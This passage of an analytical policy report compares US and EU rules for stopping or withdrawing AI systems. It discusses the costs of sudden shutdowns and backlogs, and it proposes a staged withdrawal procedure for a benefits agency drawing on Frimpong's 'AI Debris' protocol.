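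Under the directive, operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate" AI that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive does not specify who decides whether to withdraw a weapon already in use. That power presumably lies with the ordinary chain of command. The directive requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, but it does not require a service to have a fallback for fighting without the weapon.

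The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes counting the whole chain, from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, some targeting software might need the same approvals as an autonomous weapon.

The president's June 2026 memo on AI in national security ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order told the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the Pentagon would reassess existing restraints. The new version may therefore loosen the approval requirements.

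In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for US civilian agencies on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The rules also call for a fail-safe where feasible, but an automatic shutdown might satisfy that requirement even if nobody could then do the system's work. The rules exempt national security systems.

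Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system and has reason to think it breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act uses "withdraw" to mean only ending further supply, and "recall" to mean taking a system out of use where customers already have it. An organization that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. National regulators can also order a recall and give the company at most 15 working days to comply.

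These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company uses them.

| | US autonomous weapons | US civilian agencies | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
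| Who can stop a system in use | The chain of command; no official named for withdrawal | The agency | Supplier, user or national regulator |
| What requires a stop | No set level of failure | Failure to follow the minimum practices | Reason to think the system is dangerous or breaks the rules |
| Required fallback | None, but engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly | A fail-safe, where practicable | None for the user; backup plans are one way for suppliers to make a system robust |
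| Military systems | Weapons only | National security systems exempt | Exempt if used only for military purposes |

Neither the European nor the American rules require an institution to keep staff who can take over an AI system's work. A regulator could order a benefits agency to stop using a system within 15 working days when the agency would need seven months to prepare to work without it. The regulator would then have to choose between leaving claimants unpaid and leaving a dangerous system in place, and it would probably hesitate. An agency that let itself lose the ability to work without the system would in effect have made itself harder to regulate.

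### What goes wrong when a system stops suddenly

Stopping a system suddenly is right when it might do irreparable damage at any moment. In other cases, a sudden stop can do more harm than the fault that prompted it.

In late July 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software, but it updated only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an obsolete function, which began sending millions of unwanted orders on August 1. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's later account, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still had the obsolete function, so the problem spread to them. Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. Its engineers had gone back to the previous version, as a prudent institution might plan to do, without checking that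 it was safe.

A sudden stop can also reveal how much skill people have lost. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a company that dropped its software for managing clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Its accountants then found they no longer understood the calculations well enough to do them confidently, and had to relearn the work while clients waited.

Backlogs last much longer than the interruption that caused them. Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a day, and its staff can decide only 250 without the AI system. After 20 working days, 15,000 claims are waiting. Even if the agency then hires enough people to decide 1,200 a day, the backlog shrinks by only 200 a day and takes another 75 working days to clear.

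The agency could limit the harm by paying small waiting claims immediately and checking a sample later, accepting some overpayment, so that its 250 manual decisions a day go to the complicated claims. It needs legal authority to do this, and should get it before the emergency.

### Removing the system

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) gives the most detailed published procedure for withdrawal. It defines AI debris as what a withdrawn system leaves behind, and distinguishes six kinds: lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skills, corrupted records, work routines that still rely on the system's output, and unremedied harm to people.

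The protocol Frimpong describes has thirteen steps. The institution first signs a decision to withdraw the system and preserves its records. It then reviews incidents, data, procedures, skills and public trust. Next, it opens a way for people to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risks, makes repairs, tells the public, and records the lessons. Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol. It has no separate step for restricting dangerous uses or setting up a fallback, so it covers cleaning up more fully than keeping the work going.

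A fuller procedure would combine Frimpong's steps with the lessons of the Pentagon's removal of Claude. A benefits agency that finds its AI system is wrongly rejecting claims might proceed as follows.

1. On the first day, the agency names one person to run the withdrawal and saves the model version, its settings, and its past decisions. Engineers trying to fix or remove the system could otherwise overwrite the evidence.
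2. Within a few days, it stops the uses that do the most damage. The system may no longer reject a claim or accuse anyone of fraud, but it can still sort incoming mail.
3. It lists every use of the system, beginning with software inventories, invoices and network traffic. A survey of managers misses uses they do not know about, including those inside suppliers' products.
4. It sets up the fallback and tries it on perhaps a tenth of the claims, including some difficult ones. This shows how many people the full workload will need.
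5. It transfers the rest in stages and pauses if errors or delays exceed a limit agreed beforehand. Staff should be able to return a stage to the old system only for uses that the fault does not affect.
6. It closes the accounts and looks for remaining use. Staff are more likely to admit to using the system privately if they will not be punished for it.
7. It corrects old records and compensates people whom the system harmed.
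8. Someone outside the program reviews the withdrawal, including whether the fault could have come to light sooner.

Several of these steps can run at the same time. The third should not delay the second, since the agency already knows its most important uses. Recruitment for the fallback should start on the first day if it is likely to take the longest.

Correcting records can be the largest job in a withdrawal. If an agency's system rejected 20,000 claims and each takes an hour to recheck, ten reviewers working seven hours a day would need about 286 working days, more than a year, and the agency needs the same experienced people to decide new claims. It should start with claimants who are still going without money, and immediately mark the old rejections as unreliable so that staff do not treat them as evidence when the same people apply again. If the agency later trains another model on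 the uncorrected records, that model may learn the old errors.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long the consequences can last. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system that flagged applications for possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. That year, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. Officials had treated families harshly for reasons that went well beyond the software, so removing it could not have solved the problem.

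Frimpong's other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down women. Outsiders usually learn little about the effects of such a withdrawal, and nobody has published evidence on whether Amazon's recruiters kept any habits they formed while consulting the tool. Frimpong presents lasting effects there as plausible but unproven.

Frimpong concedes that institutions have good reason not to follow the protocol. It requires them to document their failure and name someone responsible for it, which gives the people they harmed evidence to use in court. A company that does this candidly also takes on a burden that its competitors avoid. If the protocol were voluntary, Frimpong expects it might attract only "organisations with the least to hide".

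Under the proposed solution, regulators and large customers would require the records and protect people who report failures in good faith. Aviation has such protection, and pilots report many of their own mistakes. Institutions should still have to compensate victims, because that obligation is one of their main reasons to withdraw a harmful system promptly.

In an armed service, secrecy would keep most regulators and customers from seeing the records. An inspector general or the GAO could do the review, since both have staff with security clearances and neither runs the programs. They would need access to the saved decisions as well as the service's summary. They should return after a year or so to see whether staff still follow routines built around the old system.
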